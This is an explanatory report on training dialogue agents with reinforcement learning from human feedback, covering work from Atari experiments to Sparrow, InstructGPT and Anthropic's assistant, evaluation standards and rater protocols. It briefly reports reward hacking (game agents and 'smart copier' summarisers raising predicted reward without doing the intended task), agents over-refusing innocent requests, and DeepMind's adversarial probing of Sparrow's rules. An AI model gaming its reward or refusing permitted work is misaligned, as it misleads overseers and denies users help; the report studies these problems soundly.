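# Training dialogue agents to be helpful from human comparisons of their answers

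## Why dialogue agents are trained from human choices

A dialogue agent is a language model that converses with a user in turns, where a turn is one message from either side. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers train such an agent partly on human choices. People read two or more answers to the same conversation and pick the best one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the agent to write answers that the second model rates highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Papers call the people who pick the answers labelers, crowdworkers, annotators or participants. This report uses "rater" for all of them and "comparison" for each judgement they make.

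The method is older than ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to written text in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 and 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used it to build systems that answer questions and hold conversations.

### From predicting text to holding a conversation

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or chunks of words). As Lambert explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), the model predicts the next token from the ones before it and produces a passage by repeating that step. Because the model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the same opening can lead to many different continuations. Raters often compare answers produced this way, by running one model several times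 on the same prompt.

A model that has learned from web pages may well follow a question with four more questions instead of an answer, since some web pages are lists of questions. The easiest remedy is a prompt, which is text that the developers place in front of the conversation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used a prompt to build the first version of Sparrow, DeepMind's question-answering dialogue agent. They started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and hand-wrote a sample dialogue between a User and an Agent in which the Agent behaves well. To get a reply, the system joins this prompt, the conversation so far and the name of the next speaker, and the model continues the transcript.

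Prompting a model doesn't change its parameters, and the model keeps doing what it learned to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not by itself close that gap.

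Fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters by training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example answers, called demonstrations when people write them, and the model learns to give those answers a high probability. This teaches format and manner quickly, but imitation has known weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the training objective doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a minor one, such as a slightly odd synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor demonstrations along with the good ones. And a model trained only to continue human text can make mistakes when it has to continue its own. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, add that training on demonstrations alone is unlikely to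 take a model far beyond the performance of the people who wrote them.

Reinforcement learning does without the example answer. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The rule by which it acts is its policy. For a dialogue agent the policy is the language model itself: given a conversation x, it writes an answer y, token by token, with probability

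π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and the reward usually arrives once, for the complete answer. Nobody has to write the ideal reply. Something does have to supply the number, though, and in a conversation there is no scoreboard to read it from.

### No program for a good answer

Glaese and colleagues start from the problem that many machine learning systems work on tasks where no program computes the objective. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) acknowledges that success in dialogue is hard even to describe in words.

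Researchers in the 2010s borrowed automatic metrics from machine translation (BLEU and METEOR) and summarisation (ROUGE). These metrics measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer written by a person. That is reasonable for translation, because the source text fixes most of what a correct output must contain, but a conversation allows a much wider range of replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests a film for the evening. The reference reply turns the idea down and suggests doing something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Either reply would be fine, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

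Liu and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings. On conversations from Twitter, the best word-overlap metric, a version of BLEU that looks at single words and pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, while METEOR and ROUGE stayed below 0.2. On technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric had a correlation reliably different from zero. The human judges were consistent with each other. When they were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) later reported correlations with human evaluation of −0.88 for one version of BLEU and −0.80 for ROUGE, meaning that more overlap went with lower human ratings. An agent trained to raise such a metric could easily have become worse to talk to.

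People could grade the agent's behavior instead, but reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to pay someone to grade. The solution came from research unrelated to language.

### From video games to text

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the game's score or the robot's built-in reward. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The agent kept training and producing new clips while people compared some of them and the network learned from the new comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

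On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained in the ordinary way with the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned most of the games to some degree, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The most informative result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It is difficult to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, or to steer such a robot through one by hand, but easy to recognise the better of two attempts. The same is plausibly true, to some extent, of helpful answers, and the later work on language relies on that assumption.

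Other findings from 2017 carried over too. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and feedback had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the goal, and the policy was optimized for that part alone. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. The resulting agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, but the team again found reward hacking, where an agent raises the predicted reward without doing what people had in mind.

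In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Raters picked the best of four continuations of a text, so they had to read the opening only once to judge all four. For simple matters of style, such as continuing a book excerpt in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

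Summarisation went less smoothly. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The policy had learned what the raters rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking accuracy by looking for copied sentences, a quick test that copied summaries always pass.

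Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a problem of data quality and gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about 5%. People also preferred summaries from training against the learned reward to those from training against ROUGE.

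This earlier work trained models for one narrow task at a time. Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, with 40 contractors writing demonstrations and ranking outputs. Raters preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, only 8.4% of the prompts used for the rankings were chat, while most prompts asked for a piece of writing.

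### The loop in a dialogue agent

Suppose a user has been asking Sparrow about the astronauts on the International Space Station and then asks, "What do they do up there?" The current policy samples several answers. A rater reads the conversation and the answers and picks the best one. The developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model takes in a conversation with one candidate answer and returns a score that predicts how raters would choose.

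The next stage does not need the raters. The policy generates answers to a large number of conversations, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The improved policy then supplies the candidates for the next round of comparisons. As in Pong, these new comparisons matter because the reward model was trained on an older policy's answers and can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. A prompt or a set of demonstrations can provide the passable policy needed for the first round.

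Four systems from 2021 and 2022 follow this outline in different ways. In Sparrow, raters chose among candidate answers, some of which were shown beside a passage from the web as evidence. DeepMind also had people try to trick Sparrow into breaking stated rules, and trained a separate rule model on the results.

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that searches and reads the web through a text-only browser before it answers. Nakano and colleagues gathered about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons for it, and raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally raise that figure above 50%, though the researchers acknowledge that it might if the model were less erratic than the demonstrators.

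*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. GopherCite answers single questions and does not hold conversations, but Sparrow uses its method of presenting evidence. GopherCite's team repeated the full training loop four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations.

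Anthropic's early assistant had the broadest scope of the four. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited crowdworkers to ask for help with any task that could be done through text and to choose between two replies at every turn. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and updated both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week.

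### Human comparisons in late 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside two newer approaches. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. With rubrics, an AI model judges an answer separately on each criterion in a written list, and the system combines these judgments into a single score. A program's check takes little compute and gives a definite result, but it works mainly for mathematics and code. Rubrics also work for open-ended questions, but they depend heavily on the AI judge.

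AI models also compare answers in place of people, largely because people are expensive. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data* (2026), Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and reports that many teams new to the method use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. OpenAI still uses human raters, whom it calls AI trainers, according to a 404 Media report that Schwartz cites in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026). Some products also show ordinary users two answers and ask which they prefer. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

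## What makes a conversation successful

A reward model learns to predict raters' judgments, so the developers first have to decide what raters should look for. Researchers have proposed several standards for a good conversation. These standards give the same result in easy cases but differ in harder ones.

### Five standards

In 1997 a team at AT&T Labs, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed judging a spoken dialogue agent by whether the user completed a task and at what cost. Their main example is an automated service for train times. The evaluators start by writing down the facts that have to change hands. A caller who wants an evening train from Turin to Milan has to get three facts across to the agent (the two cities and the time of day), and the agent has to give the caller one fact, the departure time. After many such conversations, the evaluators compare the facts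 people actually exchanged with the correct ones and calculate

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of facts that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means that every fact got across correctly, and a κ of 0 means the agent did no better than chance. Costs are things a conversation should have less of, such as utterances in total, or utterances spent on clearing up misunderstandings. Performance is then

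performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and N converts each measure to the number of standard deviations it lies from its average, so that all the measures share a common scale. To set the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on, the evaluators ask users how satisfied they were and use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two agents. Agent A asks the caller to confirm each fact separately, while agent B slips the confirmation into its next question. Agent A gets more facts right (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but its conversations take about 50 utterances instead of 28, and 27 of them go on repairs instead of 10. The regression gives κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so agent B comes out ahead despite getting more facts wrong. (With only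 sixteen imaginary users, the difference falls short of statistical significance.)

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives an agent that suggests a slow local train the same credit as one that suggests the express, and gives no credit for useful information the caller didn't ask for. The weights also may not carry over to other tasks. A bigger obstacle for a general dialogue agent is that somebody has to list the necessary facts in advance, which is feasible for train times but not for "help me with my wedding speech". *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

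The philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as cooperation, in which each speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. He set out four maxims for doing this. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and not much more. Under quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for. Under relation, they should be relevant, and under manner, they should be clear and avoid ambiguity and needless length. As *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) points out, Grice did not regard the list as complete and suggested "Be polite" as a possible addition.

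*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) applies the maxims to dialogue agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the maxims identify real requirements, but that what satisfies them depends on the setting. A scientific paper needs precise language and a citation for most claims, while a school textbook can simplify to give beginners a basic understanding. They also point out that many utterances shouldn't be judged by whether they are true. "It's raining" is true or false, but advice is good if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue, and a promise is good if the speaker keeps it. An apology expresses a state of mind that a dialogue agent may not have. They conclude that there is probably no single standard for everything an agent says.

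Grice wrote his maxims about people talking to each other, and *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) rewords them for conversations between people and AI. It stresses the maxim of quantity because language models tend to give wordy answers that sound expert. It also divides the maxim of quality into truthfulness, which is whether a statement is correct, and honesty, which is whether it matches what the speaker believes.

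The remaining standards are simpler. User satisfaction is what users report when asked, usually by rating their agreement with statements about the system. Engagement is how many messages users send, how long they stay and whether they come back. It is easy to measure because a product's logs already contain it, but it can directly conflict with PARADISE, since ten extra messages would raise engagement and lower the PARADISE score. Information provided means that users got the information they asked for.

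DeepMind built Sparrow for information-seeking dialogue, which Glaese and colleagues define as a conversation whose goal is to answer the user's questions and follow-up questions. They chose it over chit-chat because success is easier to define (one example criterion is "Was the information provided?") and because a well-defined setting makes it easier to say what would count as harm. However, they measured helpfulness by how often raters preferred Sparrow's answer to the alternatives, not by asking that question. The narrower task gave raters less to consider, but they still made an overall choice.

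### Four hard cases

If a user writes, "Can you help me with my presentation?", the most useful reply is probably a question about the topic or the audience. That reply provides no information, and in PARADISE the extra exchange lowers the score, which only preventing a later misunderstanding can make up for. Both standards therefore have to be applied to more than a single reply, a problem discussed in a later section. Grice's principle handles this case well because it judges a reply by what the conversation needs at that stage. Whether the user is satisfied depends on whether they see the point of the question. Engagement rises, but it would rise just as much if the question were unnecessary.

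Suppose the user writes that their dog died last night. There are no facts to exchange, so PARADISE has nothing to measure, and an accurate explanation of kidney failure in dogs might count as providing information. Grice's maxims rule out that explanation as irrelevant but give little guidance on what to say instead. User satisfaction probably works better here than in any of the other cases. Engagement would also reflect a comforting reply, but it would reward an agent for making a lonely user dependent on it.

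Developers disagree about how much comfort an agent should offer. DeepMind's rules forbid Sparrow from claiming feelings or building a relationship with the user, and a strict rater could mark even "I'm so sorry" as a violation. Anthropic told its raters that the assistant may show empathy, as long as it doesn't claim to have a life of its own.

A third user asks what a blood test result means and gets a correct paragraph written for specialists. The agent has provided the information, and the answer would probably also pass under PARADISE, unless the evaluators checked what the user understood. But the answer violates the maxim of manner, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's contrast between the scientific paper and the textbook explains why the same paragraph could be right for a doctor. Measuring satisfaction reveals the problem only if the user minds, and some people are impressed by an answer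 they can't follow. Engagement may even rise, because a confused user has to ask again.

The last case is a justified refusal. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow said it couldn't teach that and offered to talk about something else. DeepMind presents this as good behaviour and adds that a good agent should also decline when it is appropriate to defer to people. Yet the user hasn't completed the task or received the information, and probably isn't satisfied or inclined to stay. Grice's principle doesn't help much because it depends on a purpose that both speakers accept. All five standards concern what happens between the agent and the user, while this refusal protects the owner of the car. Refusing can't count as success in itself, though, because an agent that always replies "I can't answer that" is, as Glaese and colleagues put it, perfectly harmless and not very useful.

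### Helpful, honest and harmless

Most developers adopted a division that deals with refusals by making harm a separate criterion from helpfulness. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and described more specifically what each term means.

A helpful agent clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible. It asks follow-up questions when it needs more information and redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. If someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level language poorly suited to the job, the agent might suggest another approach.

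An honest agent gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. For example, it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating what a humble expert would say. A harmless agent is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

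Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because they are "simple and memorable". They admitted that the words are ambiguous and that the best behaviour involves compromises between them. They also noted that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures. They expected whoever deploys an AI to take responsibility for how the criteria are defined and how far the AI meets them.

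DeepMind borrowed the division for Sparrow but replaced "honest" with "correct". Its raters could check a claim against evidence from the web, but they couldn't check whether the claim matched anything the model believed. Glaese and colleagues expected honesty to require other tools, such as interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model.

None of these three words is specific enough to determine which of two answers a rater should pick or what number a program should return. Developers have to supply the missing detail by relying on the raters' judgement, writing rules, or writing rubrics and longer specifications.

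### Leaving it to the raters

Anthropic's early assistant is the clearest example of relying on raters. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean, because they wanted to test the training method. Their more general reason was that people's intuitions can be easy to elicit but hard to formalise, as the backflipping robot illustrates.

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more careful checks, but early in the project about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. The team chose which workers to keep by the quality and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting things also judge answers well. It did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. When the team checked later, workers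 and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is well below the 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project.

Anthropic partly guided the workers' judgments by telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and sending them worked examples. In one, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic called a reply with an exact invented price terrible and told workers never to reward it. It rated a bare "I can't do internet searches" as good, but slightly less helpful than a reply that admits the same limitation and then offers a rough estimate. These ratings implicitly define helpfulness, at least for questions like this one.

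D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF generally works this way, with developers telling raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filtering out disagreements or merging them into a single answer. Anthropic's project fits this description in part. It discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, but it kept workers whatever their level of agreement. D'Alonzo and colleagues compare the process to a survey that doesn't meet the usual standards, such as defining the population whose opinions it is supposed to represent. If they are right, developers who say they let raters decide what is helpful have still partly defined it themselves, in instructions that the public seldom sees.

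### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind wrote its requirements down. Sparrow has 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others:

| Subject | Number of rules | Example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No harmful generalisations about groups |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | No threats |
| Posing as human | 4 | No claim to have a body |
| Misinformation | 7 | No financial advice, though general questions about investment are fine |
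| General harm | 1 | No statement that could be considered harmful |
| Helpfulness | 4 | No unnecessary repetition |

Only four of Sparrow's rules concern helpfulness. They require Sparrow to make sense, stay on topic, address the user's questions and avoid repeating itself. The rule about staying on topic allows clarifying questions when the user is unclear. Glaese and colleagues based these four rules on failures they saw in the first version of Sparrow. For the rules about harm, they relied on existing literature instead, because that version rarely said anything harmful unless a user provoked it. They also consulted a legal expert about medical, legal and financial advice. They did not aim for a complete list of rules.

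DeepMind showed each participant one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The participant then judged whether Sparrow had done so, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team collected 14,576 of these conversations and used the judgements to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule at any point in a conversation. The rule model is a version of Chinchilla. Its input is the conversation followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed the rule, and training raises the probability of the participant's answer, yes or no. Because the input includes the rule, one model can handle all of the rules.

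Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than one general rule against harmful statements. Participants held 1,078 conversations with the first version of Sparrow. In about half, they tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break the general rule, with the specific rules listed as examples of harm. Participants given a specific rule were more likely to get Sparrow to break that rule. The difference was especially large for rules like the one on financial advice, which participants apparently didn't think of on their own.

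Two new raters then judged each conversation against each rule. The researchers measured how far raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha,

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. On whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific harm rules, alpha was 0.53. On whether it had broken the general rule, alpha was 0.37 for the same conversations. So specific rules made the judgements more consistent, but 0.53 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Some rules did much worse than others, and raters agreed little about microaggressions (statements that express bias in subtle ways). Being specific doesn't help much if the thing itself is hard to see.

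More consistent labels should also be easier for a model to learn. The researchers trained the rule model on 70% of the 538 conversations that targeted a specific rule, and trained a general classifier, which only labels a conversation safe or unsafe, on the same data. They compared the two on the remaining 30% using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen conversation with a violation gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The rule model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it.

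The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having rules. The rule model produced a text answer to a question, while the general classifier used a new output layer trained from scratch. Some of the gap may come from that difference. The test set was also small, with roughly 160 conversations.

People can disagree about whether an agent broke a rule, even a written one. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion their team had about one dialogue with Sparrow. The user asks for help finding a boyfriend, then says they'd like someone "kind and caring, like you". Sparrow replies that it can't feel love and is clearly not a male. One researcher objects that Sparrow has assumed the user is a woman. Another points out that it hasn't, since the user asked for a boyfriend, and the first agrees. A third notices that "clearly not a male" leaves open whether Sparrow has a gender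 at all. They conclude that Sparrow followed the rule they started with but may have broken a different one.

### Rubrics and published specifications

A rubric also lists criteria, but it can reward good qualities as well as forbid bad ones, and developers can write a new rubric for each kind of task or even each prompt. The simplest way to combine the AI judge's assessments is a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

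where f₁ is the judge's assessment on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this approach to test when an assistant should use what it remembers about the user. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other did not. With ordinary instructions for using memory, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. With instructions to personalise as much as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A developer whose rubric rewarded answers for referring to what the assistant knows about the user would have been wrong about half the time.

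The researchers had a language model write the criteria instead. They gave it ten comparisons at a time, along with people's choices, and it proposed criteria that might explain those choices. After duplicates were merged, one run produced twelve criteria: three about the use of memory and nine about the general quality and form of the answer. An AI judge or a simple count compared the two answers on each criterion, and a logistic regression found the weights that best predicted people's choices. For people whose data was not used to build it, this rubric model predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time. An AI judge that picked the better answer directly was right 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%.

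These figures come from only 291 pairs, all with a strong preference for one side. The comparison also favours the rubric model, because it learned from other participants' choices in the same study and the others did not. Still, 72.8% may be close to the best achievable. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they picked the same side in 73.9% of the cases where their original preference was strong.

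The rubric model closely resembles PARADISE. Both measure several components of quality and fit the weights to human judgements. In the rubric model, a language model also proposes the components, but human choices still determine how much each one counts.

Another way to combine the two is to use rubrics for some requirements and comparisons for others. The StepFun-Audio Team did this for a spoken conversation model, described in its *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team reports that training only on answers a program can verify had made such models accurate but terse and emotionally flat. Its reward model applies a rubric to explicit requirements, such as a format or an instruction the user gave several turns ago. For implicit ones, such as tone or natural flow, it compares the whole answer with a reference answer. The team trained on both kinds of judgement together because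 training on one after the other made the model forget some of what it had learned.

Step-Audio-R1.5 scored 41.2 on a test of multi-turn spoken conversation, up from 24.6 for its predecessor. Its score on spoken mathematics fell slightly, from 95.1 to 93.7. The team also changed earlier stages of training and didn't run a version with only rubrics or only comparisons, so we can't tell from these scores how much either contributed. The tests scored written replies to spoken input, so they are weak evidence of whether the conversations felt more natural.

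A behaviour specification is a longer document that describes how a model should behave in general and which goal should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public examples. Publishing a specification lets outsiders object to its contents and compare the model's behaviour with it. Someone still has to judge whether a particular answer meets a general principle.

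### One overall choice or a list of criteria

An overall choice between answers can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down, like whether a joke was well timed. But raters respond only to what they notice. Glaese and colleagues wrote rules against claiming to have a body or to have taken actions in the real world because they thought raters might not penalise such statements otherwise. Many of the raters who chose between Sparrow's answers had never worked on the rules, and may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it. An overall choice also doesn't record the rater's reasons. If raters prefer an answer that is both clearer and longer, a reward model can't learn from that choice alone which of the two mattered.

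Lists of rules direct raters' attention and keep the reasons for their judgements separate, but their writers can leave things out. In at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted the general harm rule, participants found a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. That is a small share, but the participants were looking specifically for harm. A list of what makes an answer helpful is likely to have wider gaps, since there are many more ways to help. An answer could also follow all four of Sparrow's helpfulness rules and still be dull, badly organised or far too technical. Long lists are also hard to use. People can't keep more than a handful of rules in mind, so DeepMind limited raters to five at a time.

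A list needs weights too, and the obvious choice of treating all criteria equally has odd results. When Sparrow samples several answers and returns the best one, it multiplies a term for the predicted preference by the geometric mean of the rule scores,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that Sparrow followed one of the n rules. Suppose there are 23 rules, and an answer certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 10% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is then about 0.90. An answer that very probably contains a threat loses a tenth of its combined score, exactly as much as one that very probably repeats itself, and a moderately higher predicted preference can make up for either. Developers can correct this without collecting new data, since they have a separate judgement for each rule and can change the weights afterwards. With a single overall choice,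 the weights are whatever each rater happened to apply.

DeepMind used both approaches. It used rules mainly to limit harm and false claims, and relied on raters' overall choices for most of what makes an answer helpful. This division makes sense because rules improved agreement about harm, where one bad sentence can decide the judgment, and DeepMind ran no equivalent test for helpfulness.

DeepMind's researchers mostly wrote the criteria themselves, with advice from experts. Glaese and colleagues wanted users and affected groups to help write them in future, and warned that the same training method could enforce harmful rules just as easily.

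### Objections to "helpful, honest and harmless"

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, make the broadest case against the whole approach. They accept that human feedback has improved language models, but argue that it falls far short of making AI safe or ethical, partly because its criteria are vague.

They object in particular to Anthropic's decision not to define "helpful", which they think leads to inconsistent judgements and avoids the responsibility that Askell and colleagues had placed on developers. Raters can't define it neutrally either, because they have an incentive to choose what they think their mostly American or Western employers want. One study the critics cite found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

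Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argue that developers often reduce helpfulness to doing what the user asks. This view leaves out help that questions the request and makes every refusal look unhelpful. Training for harmlessness can then produce agents that refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Linux process. Making an agent pleasant to talk to creates another problem, because a phrase like "I'm sorry" suggests an inner life that, in their view, the model lacks. They trace sycophancy, which a later section covers, to the same pursuit of apparent helpfulness.

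These points rest on an argument from safety engineering. Software can do so many things that nobody can state exactly what it should and should not do, a problem the engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". A general-purpose agent is an extreme case. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues therefore want safety work to cover the institutions and settings in which people use the agent, as well as the model.

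Some of these objections apply more to what developers did than to the criteria themselves. Askell and colleagues explicitly included redirecting a misguided request under helpfulness, and DeepMind wrote rules against posing as human. DeepMind's experiment also suggests that developers can make criteria less vague, since agreement rose when specific rules replaced a general one. DeepMind avoided some of the curse of flexibility by restricting Sparrow to information-seeking dialogue, but a company that sells a general assistant can't do the same.

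*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025), a position paper, probably offers the best answer to the charge of vagueness, although it does not respond directly to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. It defends the three criteria while acknowledging that they are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, and proposes ranking them according to context. Developers would first define the setting and assess its risks, then decide which criterion takes priority. On this view, a medical service and a tool for writing fiction could both be helpful, honest and harmless while ranking the three differently.

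This fits with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that the same maxim requires different things in different settings, and it gives developers a way to handle conflicts that the three words alone don't settle. It is a weaker answer to the objection about whose values count, because someone still has to set the priority order for each context. If the developer does, users and affected groups have no more say than before.

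## What raters compare and what their choice records

Each comparison records the conversation, the candidate answers and which one the rater marked as best. A reward model uses many thousands of these records to learn what raters want, so it can't learn anything the records leave out.

### Comparisons and other kinds of feedback

An absolute rating places a single answer on a scale. Google used this kind of feedback for its dialogue agent LaMDA. According to Glaese and colleagues, people labelled whole transcripts for quality and safety, and Google collected no choices between answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with only two levels, usually from an ordinary user who has seen only one answer. (Such ratings matter in the GPT-4o episode, which a later section describes.)

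Instead of writing a demonstration from scratch, a worker can correct an answer that the model wrote, and the correction can be turned into a comparison. Late in its project, Anthropic let some workers edit one of the assistant's replies, then stored the edited version as the winner and the original as the loser. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of their last batch of data.

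Comparisons have two main advantages. As with the backflipping robot, a rater can recognise the better answer without being able to produce it. Raters also don't need a shared scale. A strict rater might give two answers 3 and 2 out of 5 and a generous one 5 and 4, but both prefer the same answer.

The main drawback is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the winning answer is. Suppose a rater would have scored one pair of answers 5 and 4, a second pair 5 and 1, and a third pair 2 and 1. All three comparisons would record only that the first answer won. The winner of the third pair is a bad answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

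Enough comparisons can restore some of the missing information. If raters choose one kind of answer over another 95% of the time, the gap between the two is probably wider than if they choose it 55% of the time. But this frequency reflects how reliably people notice a difference, not how much the difference matters. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake could lose more often than one with a wrong medicine dose that few raters spot.

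### Two protocols

Anthropic's workers wrote the user's side of the conversation themselves:

1. The worker sends a message asking for help with something.
2. The assistant returns two replies, which may come from the same model or from two different ones.
3. The worker chooses the more helpful and honest reply, using a scale that also shows how strong the preference is.
4. The chosen reply joins the conversation, and the worker writes the next message.

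A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, with replies from a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much like a prompted one. For the second batch, of 52,000, Anthropic used reranking, in which the model usually wrote 16 candidates and an early reward model selected which ones to show the worker. The last 22,000 comparisons, gathered over about five weeks, used replies from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Workers in the later batches were therefore mostly choosing between better replies than in the first.

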